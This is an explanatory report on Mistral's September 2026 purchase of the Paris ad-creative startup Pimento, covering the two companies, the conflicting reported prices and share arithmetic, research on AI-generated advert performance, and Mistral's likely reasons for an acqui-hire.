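# Mistral's purchase of the advertising software startup Pimento, September 2026

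## The purchase and the two companies

In September 2026 the French AI company Mistral bought Pimento, a Paris startup whose software used generative AI to make adverts. The news site L'Informé reported the deal on 21 September, and Mistral confirmed it the same day, giving the price only as "several million euros". Pimento's staff were to join the teams that build Vibe, Mistral's AI assistant. Pimento was Mistral's third known acquisition of the year.

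### Mistral

Mistral AI started in Paris in April 2023. Its founders include Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google's DeepMind laboratory, and Guillaume Lample, according to ActuIA, a French site that covers AI. Mensch runs the company. Mistral AI's own timeline dates its first hire to June 2023, its first model to September 2023 and its hundredth employee to September 2024.

Mistral is best known for open-weight models. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. The large American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private, so customers must send their questions to machines that the developer or a partner controls. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Mistral Medium 3.5,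 a recent example, has 128 billion weights, and customers can run it on a small number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026). Publishing the weights does not make a model fully open, since the developer can still keep the training data private and attach conditions to the licence.

This suits Mistral's main customers, organisations that don't want confidential data to leave their premises. The company's September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, reports operations in 20 countries and more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the bank HSBC. It also calls Mistral the only AI company in the world to build the "full stack" of open-weight models, the computing infrastructure under them and the products on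 top. That is a marketing claim, and Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models and runs its own cloud, seems to qualify too. But Mistral did begin with models and has been adding the other layers. Futurum Group's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* describes the same expansion and adds that Mistral's revenue is far behind that of its American rivals.

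The announcement was about Mistral's Series D, a funding round in which it sold new shares for €3 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, with PSG Equity, which already owned part of Mistral, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages, as co-leads. Mistral AI called it the largest equity round that any European technology company had completed, and put its post-money valuation at more than €21 billion. That is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares, including the money just raised. On those figures, the investors in the round received about 14% of Mistral.

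A year earlier, in September 2025, Mistral had raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, according to *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), by the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts. The valuation had now nearly doubled, as Euronews reported in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) on 8 September, the day of the announcement. Some of the increase was the new €3 billion itself. Without it, investors were valuing the company at a little over €18 billion, still more than 50% above the 2025 valuation.

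Mistral had plenty of money when the Pimento deal became public two weeks later. But it had said it would spend the new funding on research, computing capacity, infrastructure and commercial growth, and did not mention buying companies. A purchase for several million euros would hardly have needed a round of that size.

### Vibe, formerly Le Chat

Pimento's staff were to work on a general chatbot that Mistral had released on 26 February 2024 under an earlier name, Le Chat. Mistral AI's launch post, *Le Chat* (2024), presented it as "a first demonstration" of what customers could build with the company's models. Over the next two years Mistral added web search, a voice mode, a document editor, image generation and a memory of earlier conversations, according to TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review*. The German developer Black Forest Labs supplied the image generator.

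Mistral renamed its assistant Le Chat to Vibe on 28 May 2026, at its AI Now Summit in Paris, according to Futurum Group. The Decoder points out that "Vibe" had until then been the name of Mistral's tool for programmers. Mistral said it made the change so that customers would have "one agent and one licence across work and code". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes, whereas a chatbot mainly answers. Vibe can go through a user's inbox and calendar, research a question and draft a document, or write and correct code. TechRadar read the change as a sign that Mistral now regarded the assistant as a product for businesses.

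The renaming changed little for existing users, who kept their accounts, subscriptions and conversations, according to Mistral AI's help page *Le Chat is now Vibe*. They found three modes: Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks and Code for programming. Mistral AI explains in its documentation that Chat and Work have been a single mode "since September 22", because users previously had to pick a tab before they could start a task. The documentation gives no year, but the tabs date only from the renaming, so it is presumably 2026. If so, Mistral simplified Vibe the day after news of the Pimento deal broke, too early for the Pimento team to have contributed much. Any later assessment of the team's effect on Vibe should therefore start after that change.

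### Pimento

Florent Facq and Tomás Yany founded Pimento in October 2022. The date comes from *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (Dina, 2026), the fullest account of the deal in English. Yany had been an engineer at Apple and at Nabla, a French company that makes AI software for doctors. Facq had been a director at Pass Culture, the French state scheme that gives young people credit to spend on things like books and concerts. These career details come from L'Informé's report, *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d’une start-up spécialisée dans la pub* (Paquette and Rees, 2026), though Dina describes Yany's job at Apple as AI research.

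Pimento began as a tool for making moodboards, the collages of images designers use to settle on a look. By 2026 it produced images and short animations for social media adverts. That made it an adtech company, a term for businesses whose software makes, places or measures advertising. Much of the industry's software decides, often by automatic auction, whose advert appears on which screen. Pimento's software produced the content of the advert itself, which the trade calls ad creative.

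Pimento was a small company with one known funding round, a €3 million seed round in December 2023. According to Dina, the venture capital firms Partech and Cygni Capital led it. Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Stanislas Polu, a co-founder of the AI startup Dust, also invested their own money. In August 2026, a few weeks before the sale, Tech.eu's database still showed no later round and marked the next one as "overdue" compared with similar startups. That label comes from a rough statistical estimate and doesn't establish that Pimento was running out of money or had tried to raise more, but nearly three years is a long time for a startup to operate on one seed round and its own sales.

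Paquette and Rees report that Pimento had support from Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, but do not specify whether it was in shares, a loan or a grant. Bpifrance is also a shareholder in Mistral and took part in its Series D.

### How the news came out

L'Informé, which covers French business, published its report at 14:44 on Monday 21 September. Paquette and Rees wrote that Mistral was about to close the purchase, put the price at about €3.8 million, and cited a source close to the deal on what Mistral wanted from it. They quote the source as saying "notre agent conversationnel Vibe" ("our assistant Vibe"), which suggests that the source works at Mistral or speaks for it.

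Mistral confirmed the purchase to the news agency AFP the same day and put the price at "several million euros", the only price it has given. On Tuesday 22 September, Sifted, which covers European startups, reported a much higher value of €12.7 million in cash and shares, based on documents its reporters had reviewed. Dina compared the two accounts in The Next Web on Wednesday and noted that Mistral had confirmed neither figure. By then Facq had written on LinkedIn that the team would concentrate on Vibe's user experience, meaning how easily people find and use what the assistant can do. Dina learned of the post through the French startup site Maddyness.

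The companies themselves have confirmed that the purchase took place, that it cost several million euros and that the team went to Vibe. The precise prices come from L'Informé's unnamed sources and Sifted's documents.

No exact closing date for the deal has been published. In a purchase of this kind, the buyer and sellers normally commit themselves to a contract at signing, then exchange the shares and payment at closing, which can follow at once or months later. Paquette and Rees reported on 21 September that Mistral was about to close the deal, and Dina wrote two days later that it "has acquired" Pimento. By 16 October, *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026), an article on the trade site FrenchWeb, listed Pimento among Mistral's completed purchases, so late September is a reasonable guess. The date has some practical importance because promises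 to staff about pay and shares often run from closing.

### What kind of deal it was

In an acquisition, one company takes control of another, usually by buying all or most of its shares from their owners. At a startup like Pimento, the owners are typically the founders, the investors and perhaps some employees, so it is hard to tell from a price of several million euros how much any one engineer received.

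An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff rather than to run its business. The buyer gets a group of people who already work well together, and the product they built may shrink or disappear because they now have another job. Mistral's account of the Pimento deal fits this description closely. In the press, however, Kitson (2026) wrote in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026* that Mistral was entering the business of online marketing campaigns, while Paquette and Rees treated the future of Pimento's advertising business as an open question.

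Kitson, citing the site Konsulteer, reports that Mistral paid cash for 48% of Pimento and issued new Mistral shares for the rest. Cash has a fixed value, and a seller can spend it immediately. Mistral's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so they have no daily price, and a holder who wants to sell must find a private buyer or wait for an event such as a stock market listing. By then the shares may be worth several times as much, or much less.

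Paying in shares saves the buyer cash and gives the sellers a reason to care how the buyer does. But issuing new shares shrinks the existing owners' percentage stakes, which is called dilution. Someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it; after the company issues one more share, those 10 shares are 9.9% of the total. Payment in shares also makes a price harder to report, because the total depends on how each share is valued, and a reporter who hears only about the cash will arrive at a lower figure.

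### The third of at least five

Press reports in September called Pimento Mistral's third acquisition of 2026, which was right for the deals then public. The first was Koyeb, a French cloud company, in February, which Dina describes as Mistral's first acquisition ever. Emmi AI, an Austrian specialist in industrial simulation, followed in May. In mid-October FrenchWeb reported the purchase of the design studio New Material as the fourth known deal of the year. The startup SkipLabs followed on 6 November, and its six engineers joined Mistral to form a new team, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages*. That makes at least five acquisitions in about nine months, and there could be others, since a private company can buy a very small one without announcing it.

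## What Pimento's software did, and whether such software works

The moodboard tool that Pimento started with and the advert software it was selling by 2026 were quite different products.

### From moodboards to finished adverts

A designer usually starts from a brief, a short document that states a project's purpose and audience. Pimento's first product helped turn a brief into a moodboard with images, text and colours, according to Best of AI's *Pimento turns creative briefs into visual mood boards using generative AI* (2023), which summarises an article from the launch.

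In its press release of 7 December 2023, Pimento (2023) announced a test version and claimed several dozen users, including art directors, agencies and animation studios. They were using it to create brands, design an animated film and prepare advertising campaigns.

French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week* describes how this version worked. Pimento had a basic image model, built on open-source AI, and put a separate copy in each customer's account. The customer uploaded photographs, artworks or existing brand material, and the software trained that copy on them so that new images would have similar colours, shapes and style. The customer then typed the brief. If the software produced a good cartoon cat with the wrong eyes, the customer could change only the eyes, for instance by supplying a picture of better ones.

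French Tech Journal did not name the open-source models. Dina does not identify the image or language models behind the later product, and neither do Paquette and Rees, so it is hard to tell how much of the technology was Pimento's own.

The founders chose moodboards after several months of interviews with people who produce games, films, fashion shows and marketing campaigns. They divided the work into finding ideas, producing the material and distributing it. Many companies, including Adobe and Figma, already sold AI for production, and distribution was crowded too, so finding ideas looked like the gap in the market.

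By 2026 Pimento had moved into producing adverts anyway. A likely reason is that marketing departments need a moodboard once per campaign but need new adverts all the time, so adverts are easier to sell by subscription. The pitch also changed. In 2023 Yany argued that "the trained and professional judgment of creative people is crucial", in the English version Silicon Canals published. The software was later described on G2, a software comparison site, as reducing customers' need for "extensive design teams".

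The move from moodboards to finished adverts also made the AI's mistakes more serious. Facq told French Tech Journal that when the AI got something wrong, the result could give a team a new idea. That is true of a moodboard, which the public never sees, but a finished advert is no good if it shows the wrong product.

### One campaign, step by step

Marjolet, an invented cosmetics brand, wants to advertise a sunscreen that comes in a short green tube with a white cap and "SPF 50" on the front. The steps below follow published descriptions of Pimento's product, but Marjolet's answers and the software's mistakes are also invented.

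Marjolet's marketing manager begins with little more than "something fresh for the summer". Paquette and Rees describe how Pimento's AI, Pix, questioned users until a vague idea became a definite request. For Marjolet it might ask who buys the sunscreen, whether the advert should sell tubes or make the brand better known, and how the product differs from its competitors. The software chooses the questions and turns the answers into a brief, and the manager has to check that the brief describes this sunscreen and these customers. A bad brief is easy to miss because it can read well. "Feel good in the sun", for example, would suit any sunscreen. If most of Marjolet's buyers are parents of small children and nobody mentions it, every advert that follows will address the wrong people.

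Kitson lists three inputs to the software: the brief, the brand's identity and the performance of its past campaigns. Brand identity means things like the logo, colours and tone of the writing. According to the product description on G2's *Pimento Reviews*, which shows no reviews, users could also place their product in advert formats that had already worked for them or for other brands.

Past results can easily mislead. Suppose Marjolet's best advert last year showed the tube on a beach towel. The software might reasonably propose more adverts with towels. But if that advert ran during a heatwave or offered 20% off, the towel may not have contributed to its success, and only someone who remembers the campaign would know. Borrowing another brand's format carries a different risk, that the new advert may remind people of the competitor. The published descriptions also leave unclear how the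 software used past results. It may just have reused successful layouts, or it may have predicted how many clicks a new advert would get, which is much harder.

The software then produced the adverts. Pix and the user arrived at a slogan or an image, and the tool could turn the brief into animations for video banners, Instagram stories and Reels (short videos). G2 lists the maximum video length as eight seconds. At this stage the software made most of the visible choices: the setting, the light, the position of the tube, the wording and the movement.

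The main thing to check is whether the picture shows the product accurately. An image model generates a picture that fits its instructions and examples, and unless the developer takes special care, it draws a new sunscreen tube instead of reproducing the real one. The tube may be too tall or have a cap of the wrong color, and the label may give the wrong SPF, misstating how well the sunscreen protects people. In an animation, the tube can also change shape halfway through.

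These faults are common in the field, and nothing published shows how often Pimento's software made them. *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that uses a second AI, trained on human judgements, to tell usable images from unusable ones. It compares this method with a simpler one, giving the image model a list of faults to avoid, which included products that float, are the wrong size, have an irregular shape or have table legs. *Multi-Object Advertisement Creative Generation* (Gao, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still treats showing the product faithfully in a realistic scene as a central difficulty, and describes a system that lets advertisers adjust individual images.

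Part of Pimento's answer was to let users edit the adverts. According to G2, the adverts had editable layers for text, shapes and logos. A layer is a part of the picture that the user can change without touching the rest, so Marjolet could retype a wrong slogan or move a badly placed logo. But if a misshapen tube was part of the generated picture underneath, the user would have to generate the image again or repair it in other software.

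Much of the appeal of such software is that a team can make 20 adverts, test 20 ideas and spend its money on the best. But if 18 of the 20 show the same tube on the same towel under slightly different skies, Marjolet is testing only about three ideas and will learn little. G2 describes the output as "100% brand-safe", meaning that it matches the brand's tone, colours and style. Software can check a shade of green exactly, but it can't guarantee that a joke about sunburn suits a company that sells to worried parents, because that is a matter of judgement.

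Finally, users could post the adverts straight to their campaigns. This saves time but removes a natural point for someone to check the advert before the public sees it. A careful company would still have a person approve each advert first, especially for products like sunscreen, where a wrong number on the label could do harm.

### Customers and other claims

Dina reports that Pimento's website claimed the company worked with more than 180 brands. Numeum's *Pimento*, an undated entry in a French trade association's directory, lists "1000+ leading teams", including the advertising agencies Havas and VML. Both claims could be true, since one brand may have several teams and an agency may work for dozens of brands. Neither shows how many customers were still using the software in 2026, or how many were paying, since a company can count free trials as customers.

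The accounts allow a rough check. Paquette and Rees put Pimento's 2025 operating income, which is sales plus items such as subsidies, at €730,000, or about €4,000 for each of the 180 brands. Most of the brands therefore probably paid little, had stopped paying, or had never paid. With that income, Pimento was not a large advertising company, though it told customers that the brands included real businesses in online retail, cosmetics and food.

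According to G2's description, videos "can increase click-through rates by up to 20%", with no test cited. That figure is the best case, and the comparison seems to be between videos and still images, in which case the claim would apply to video adverts from any supplier. Paquette and Rees also report that Pimento promised to save a lot of time on each campaign, but they give no figures.

### Whether AI-made adverts do better

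Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Pimento. Researchers have tested other AI systems that make adverts, mostly by measuring the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions (times the advert appeared).

The most recent of these studies is one of the most favourable to AI. Remi Daviet of the business school INSEAD and Yohei Nishimura of the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran Instagram adverts for an outdoor-activities company, with AI-generated landscapes as backgrounds. Their paper, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, describes a system that combines an image generator with two other models, one to predict whether a picture would be acceptable to the brand and one to predict how many people would click. The researchers tested pictures in nine rounds and used each round's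 results to choose the next batch.

The final set had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, about 50% higher than the 0.65% for a professional designer's work, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), the publisher's press release. A rival AI system that aimed only for attractive pictures reached 0.78%, so more than half of the lead depended on something beyond generating good-looking images, presumably the repeated testing. The test involved only one company and one designer. When the researchers ran the AI pictures again 18 months later, in a busy booking season, the pictures got 3.38% against 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign. The lead had shrunk to about 4%, which is hard to reconcile with the "dramatically" in the press release's title, though INFORMS presents the result as confirmation that the effect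 lasts.

Pimento promised adverts that were both effective and faithful to the brand. Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Online Appendix*, compared the pictures that their models rated most likely to attract clicks with those rated best suited to the brand, and found limited overlap.

A much larger study found no average advantage for AI. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used data on about 305,000 adverts from Taboola, a company that places adverts on news sites. The adverts ran in the summer of 2023, when Taboola had just given advertisers a free image generator. The researchers picked out 1,186 small natural experiments, comprising 4,633 adverts, in which the same advertiser had created AI and human versions for the same campaign on the same day.

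Overall, the AI adverts in this group had a higher click-through rate, at 0.76% against 0.65% for the others. But some campaigns attract more clicks than others whatever the picture, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared adverts only within the same campaign. Their basic estimate is that AI images got about 7% fewer clicks, with a margin of error from roughly 19% fewer to 6% more.

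AI images got more clicks when they didn't look artificial. Exner and colleagues asked people to judge whether each picture was made by AI. The AI images that people took for human work or couldn't classify had a click-through rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.62% for those that looked like AI. Taboola's tool used Stable Diffusion 2, an image model from 2022, and better models have come out since, so AI images may well do better on average today. The researchers found that newer models produced less artificial-looking pictures, though the results still varied a lot.

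Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose compared adverts made by human experts, expert adverts modified by AI, and adverts AI made from scratch. The adverts AI made from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' own, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025), but AI changes to a human design brought no significant improvement. The researchers' explanation is that an existing design leaves the AI too little freedom.

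With that freedom, the AI can misrepresent an advertiser's product. The field test ran on Google's network of banner adverts, and The Decoder notes that some of the fully generated adverts showed a changed product design. Marjolet can't use a picture of a tube that looks better than the one it sells. Pimento's software worked from brand material and proven formats, so it probably fell somewhere between the two AI methods, and the 19% would be a generous guess at its effect.

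The field sample was also fairly small. The only figure for its size, 105,999 impressions, comes from *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* by Dataiads, a company that sells advertising software. At the average click-through rate in the Taboola data, 0.71%, that would mean about 750 clicks across all the versions, few enough for chance to move the result by several points. Telling people that AI had made an advert had a larger effect in Lee and colleagues' study, reducing clicks by 31.5%. An advertiser who has to disclose the use of AI could therefore lose more clicks than the AI had gained.

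All these figures measure clicks rather than sales. People sometimes click out of curiosity or by accident, and an advert that flatters the product may attract customers who then return it. For the Taboola campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retailer, where AI helped with some tasks. But when it wrote the titles of Google adverts, sales did not rise, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. None of this research measures how adverts affect a brand's reputation over several years, which may matter more to a cosmetics company than this month's clicks.

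The case that such software saves time is stronger than the case that it makes better adverts. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared adverts made by teams that included an AI agent with adverts made by teams of people only. The researchers ran the adverts on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times, and found no overall difference in click-through rate or cost per click. If an AI agent can replace a colleague and the adverts do equally well, the advertiser saves that colleague's time. How much time Pimento's customers saved would depend on how long they spent checking labels, rejecting near-copies and regenerating misshapen products, and Pimento published no figures on that.

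## How much Mistral paid

Mistral probably paid about €12.7 million for Pimento, with roughly €3.6 million in cash and the rest in new Mistral shares. Only the cash has a definite value. The two totals reported in the French and British press differ by a factor of more than three, and the most likely reason is that the lower one leaves out the shares.

### The reports and what they rest on

Mistral's phrase "several million euros" is vague, but it fits the cash payment better than the €12.7 million total, which a company would more naturally describe as "more than ten million". The phrase would be accurate if Mistral meant only the cash.

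L'Informé's figure of about €3.8 million comes from unnamed sources. Paquette and Rees wrote that Mistral "mettrait" ("would put") this sum on the table, using the conditional form that French journalists use for unconfirmed information, and did not specify whether the sum includes shares.

Sifted's figure of €12.7 million comes from documents. Dina points out that it clearly includes shares, while L'Informé's figure may not. Documents are usually better evidence than someone's memory of a negotiation. A signed contract would settle the price, but a draft would show only what the two sides were discussing.

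The only breakdown comes from the Irish trade site TechCentral, where Kitson, citing Konsulteer, reports that Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and issued 244,786 new shares for the rest, which implied a total of €12.7 million. This is second-hand at best, and the name of another outlet, Emerce, at the foot of the article suggests that the figures reached TechCentral through Emerce. The article also misspells Koyeb as "Oyeb" and says that Mistral raised its €3 billion "last week", when the announcement was almost three weeks old.

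Still, 244,786 is too exact to be a guess and probably comes from a legal document. The total also matches Sifted's, but this is weak confirmation because Konsulteer could have copied it from Sifted.

If the breakdown is right, L'Informé's sources were most likely describing only the cash part of the price. The difference between €3.8 million and €3.6 million is small enough to be loose rounding. It could also reflect a late adjustment, since buyers often change the cash payment at closing to account for the acquired company's cash and debts. This is all inference, and L'Informé may instead have reported the price from an earlier version of the deal or been wrong.

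### What one Mistral share was worth

Subtracting €3.6 million from €12.7 million leaves €9.1 million for the 244,786 shares, or about €37.18 each. The first two amounts are rounded to the nearest €100,000, so the true price per share could be from about €36.80 to €37.60.

Investors in the Series D presumably paid €37.18 per share. If so, Mistral would have about 565 million shares at a valuation of €21 billion. That share count can't confirm the price because it is calculated from it, and Mistral AI's announcement of the round includes neither figure.

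Any official share count is likely to be somewhat lower, because startup valuations usually include shares that do not exist yet, such as those that employees can buy later under option schemes. A count that includes these shares is called fully diluted. The €11.7 billion valuation in Mistral's previous round seems to have included them. ASML invested €1.3 billion at that post-money valuation, according to Orrick (2025), the law firm that advised Mistral. That comes to 11.1% of the company, which matches the stake of approximately 11% "on a fully diluted basis" given in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

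Mistral and Pimento may instead have used the share price from 2025, since they probably began negotiating before the Series D. In that case €37.18 a share corresponds to a valuation of €11.7 billion and about 315 million shares. The Series D investors, who valued Mistral at about €18 billion before their investment, would then have paid around €57 a share. At that price, the shares issued for Pimento were worth €14.0 million when the deal became public, and the whole deal €17.6 million. This ignores any shares Mistral issued between the two rounds, which would lower the €57 slightly.

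A reliable share count would show which version is closer. After the Series D, Mistral would have about 565 million fully diluted shares on the first assumption and about 367 million on the second.

The purchase barely diluted Mistral's existing owners. The new shares amount to about 0.04% of the company in the first case and 0.07% in the second, compared with about 14% for the Series D. The cash payment was also small, at 0.12% of the €3 billion Mistral had just raised.

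### How a French company pays in new shares

Mistral issues new shares directly to the sellers in exchange for their Pimento shares. French law calls this a contribution in kind (*apport en nature*), meaning that someone gets new shares by giving the company property instead of money.

The company risks accepting the property at too high a value. If a company issues €9 million of shares for a business worth €1 million, its existing owners give away part of their company for too little. Lenders may also be misled, because the accounts show €9 million of assets that could not repay €9 million of debt.

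Article L. 225-147 of the French Commercial Code therefore requires an independent valuation check. The rule applies to public limited companies and also to the simplified form of company that most French startups use. It works as follows:

1. The buyer and the sellers agree what the sellers will contribute, at what value, and how many new shares they will receive.
2. The buyer's shareholders unanimously choose an assessor, the *commissaire aux apports*. If they can't agree, a court appoints one.
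3. The assessor examines the value of the contribution and writes a report for the shareholders.
4. The shareholders vote on the valuation and the new shares. If they reduce the valuation, the sellers must expressly accept the change.
5. The company issues the shares and records the increase in its capital.

On the reported terms, this procedure would apply only to the 52% of Pimento that Mistral bought with shares. Mistral bought the other 48% for cash in an ordinary sale, where the two sides are legally free to set the price.

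The check is limited evidence of Pimento's worth. The assessor mainly checks that the contribution is not overvalued, so a price below the company's worth raises no difficulty. When valuing a small unprofitable company, the assessor can also give weight to the negotiated price, provided the buyer and seller are independent of each other. Even if a professional approved a valuation of €9.1 million as defensible for Mistral's purposes, another buyer might not have paid as much.

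French companies have to file capital increases and their amended articles of association with the commercial registry, and these filings give the number of shares. The assessor's report normally sets out the value of the contribution and how the parties calculated it. Such documents are a plausible source of the 244,786 figure, and they could also confirm or correct the 48%.

The companies also did not disclose the price of Koyeb, Mistral's first acquisition, in February. Later disclosures revealed the amount and structure of that deal, according to French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb*.

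### Two prices for one company

The reported breakdown oddly implies two different values for Pimento. Paying €3.6 million in cash for 48% would value the whole company at €7.5 million, while paying €9.1 million in Mistral shares for the other 52% would value it at €17.5 million. At those prices, someone who owned 10% of Pimento would have received €750,000 in cash or €1.75 million in shares.

There are several possible explanations. None has direct evidence behind it, and more than one may be true.

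Mistral's shares are hard to sell, so a seller might reasonably want more of them than of cash. But for the two halves of the deal to be equally valuable, each Mistral share would have to be worth about €15.93 to the person who received it, 57% less than €37.18. If €37.18 was the Series D price, that person would be valuing Mistral at €9 billion, less than the valuation at which investors had bought shares a year earlier. The Series D investors had just paid full price for shares that were equally unlisted. Some discount is likely, because an investment fund can wait years for its money more easily than an engineer with a mortgage can, but the difficulty of selling the shares is unlikely to explain a 57% discount by itself.

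The Pimento sellers may also have received a less valuable type of share. Investors in a funding round usually get preference shares, which entitle them to their money back before other owners if the company is later sold cheaply. Founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares without that protection. If the documents valued ordinary shares at the price of preference shares, the €9.1 million is too high. The difference matters most if Mistral does badly. Its investors have put in less than €6 billion in total, based on the rounds Orrick lists plus the Series D, so their right to be repaid first would cost the ordinary shareholders little in a sale at around €21 billion.

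A requirement that Pimento's founders stay at Mistral could explain more of the gap. If they have to work there for several years to keep all their shares, some of the €9.1 million is pay for future work, and they would want a higher stated figure to make up for the risk of losing part of it. Investors can't work for Mistral and generally want cash to return to their own backers, so they would naturally take the money while the founders took the shares. However, 48% would be a lot for outside investors to own after a single seed round. If the percentage is right, some founders or employees probably sold part of their holdings for cash as well.

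Timing alone could account for more than half of the difference. The two sides may have fixed the number of Mistral shares before the Series D, using the 2025 valuation, and the documents may later have valued those shares at the Series D price. Excluding the new money, investors valued Mistral about 54% more highly in September 2026 than a year before, so the shares would have been worth about €24.17 each when the parties agreed the number, or €5.9 million in total. That values the whole of Pimento at €11.4 million, much closer to the €7.5 million implied by the cash. A discount of about a third for shares that are hard to sell would close the rest of the gap. If the reported breakdown is correct, this combination seems the most plausible explanation, because neither side would have had to do anything unusual.

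But the breakdown may be wrong. If Mistral paid the €3.6 million in cash for 28% of Pimento instead of 48%, both parts of the deal would value the company at about €12.7 million. One digit could easily have been miscopied as outlets repeated each other's figures. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason not to read much into the two prices until an official document confirms the 48%.

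The €12.7 million could also be a valuation of all of Pimento rather than the total Mistral paid. Kitson's phrase "total valuation" allows this reading. In that case, the 52% would have been worth €6.6 million, each Mistral share about €27, and the whole payment about €10.2 million. But Dina's summary of Sifted's report describes the deal as worth €12.7 million "in cash and shares", so the sum of the two payments is still the better interpretation.

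### The price against Pimento's accounts

Paquette and Rees report that Pimento had operating income of €730,000 and a net loss of nearly €650,000 in 2025. Buyers often express a software company's price as a multiple of its annual sales. Pimento's sales alone are not public, so the multiples here use operating income and are probably a little lower than multiples of sales would be. L'Informé's figure of €3.8 million is about 5 times operating income, and Sifted's €12.7 million is about 17 times.

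The table shows how much the result depends on the value of a Mistral share. Every row includes the reported €3.6 million in cash.

| Value of one Mistral share | Basis for the value | Value of the 244,786 shares | Total price | Multiple of 2025 operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15.93 | Makes the cash and share parts value Pimento equally | €3.9 million | €7.5 million | 10 |
| €24.17 | 2025 price, if €37.18 was the Series D price | €5.9 million | €9.5 million | 13 |
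| €37.18 | Reported total | €9.1 million | €12.7 million | 17 |
| €57.20 | Series D price, if €37.18 was the 2025 price | €14.0 million | €17.6 million | 24 |

A price of 17 times sales would be high for an ordinary small business that spent almost twice what it took in. Investors sometimes pay that much for a software company whose sales are growing very fast, because a year or two of such growth makes the price look modest relative to sales. One year of accounts isn't enough to tell whether Pimento was growing. The person close to the deal who spoke to L'Informé said that Mistral was less interested in the customers than in the staff's skills, and a buyer with that aim would not base its price on sales.

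Pimento's accounts and known funding don't suggest that it was about to run out of money, so its founders may have had time to refuse a poor offer. If it lost €650,000 a year from its seed round in December 2023 until September 2026, it would have used about €1.8 million of the €3 million it raised. The remaining €1.2 million or so would last nearly two more years at the same rate. This is a rough estimate, because losses in 2024 and 2026 may have been quite different, and a company's loss is not the same as the cash it spends.

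### What the price meant for Pimento's investors

Besides Partech and Cygni Capital, about twenty individual investors backed Pimento, according to Paquette and Rees. The reported total is a little over four times the €3 million raised in the seed round. Because the investors owned only part of Pimento, their return depends on the size of their stake, and they did not necessarily quadruple their money.

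That share is not public, but suppose the seed investors received 25% of the company for their €3 million, which would have valued Pimento at €12 million in 2023. If all shareholders received the same price per share in 2026, a sale at €12.7 million would bring these investors about €3.2 million. That is roughly their money back after nearly three years, a poor but common result for a venture capital fund. At €3.8 million, they would have received only €950,000 and lost more than two-thirds of their investment.

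Venture capital funds usually protect themselves against such losses by holding preference shares. If Pimento's investors had a right to recover their €3 million first, a total price of €3.8 million would have left €800,000 for the founders, employees and any other owners. Mistral wanted these people to work for it, and giving most of the money to investors would have been a poor way to attract them. This is another reason to think that €3.8 million was only the cash part of the price.

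A weakness of this argument is that Mistral could have offered the staff shares or bonuses in their new employment contracts, outside the purchase price. The team could then have received generous terms even if the price for the company was low. Such payments would also be missing from every total given here, except Sifted's if the documents it saw covered them.

If all €3.6 million in cash went to the seed investors, they received 20% more than they had put in, or between 6% and 7% a year. That would explain why the cash is slightly larger than the seed round, but no published account identifies who took cash and who took shares.

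### The price per employee

For the purchase of a team, price per person would be a better measure than a multiple of income. Neither Mistral's public statements nor press reports on the deal give Pimento's headcount, but the accounts allow a rough estimate.

Pimento had an operating income of €730,000 and a loss of €650,000 in 2025, so its net costs were about €1.38 million. If an average employee cost €80,000 a year, including the employer's social security contributions, that would have covered at most about 17 people. But Pimento also had to pay for computing, software and probably an office. If staff made up two-thirds of its costs, it had 11 or 12 employees.

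If Pimento had 12 employees, the reported total comes to about €1.06 million per person, and the €3.6 million in cash to €300,000. If it had 17, the figures are about €750,000 and €210,000. These averages don't show what any individual received, and some employees may not have moved to Mistral. If only eight moved, Mistral paid almost €1.6 million for each person it gained.

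## Why Mistral bought Pimento, judged beside its other purchases of 2026

Mistral probably bought Pimento for its staff. People on both sides of the deal described it that way, and Pimento's sales were too small to matter to Mistral. Some of the trade press instead saw a move into marketing software, which could still prove right because the future of Pimento's product is unclear from coverage of the deal.

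### A team or a marketing business

Mistral says that Pimento's staff will join its engineering and product teams to work on Vibe, according to Dina. This fits Facq's statement that the team would concentrate on user experience, since product staff decide how people will use software. The source who spoke to Paquette and Rees gave the same account and added that the team's skills mattered more to Mistral than Pimento's customers did.

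All three statements may be Mistral's version of events, since Facq was joining the company and the source probably speaks for it. That version is still believable, because a company that planned to sell marketing software would normally want people to know, especially Pimento's existing customers, who had to decide whether to renew their subscriptions.

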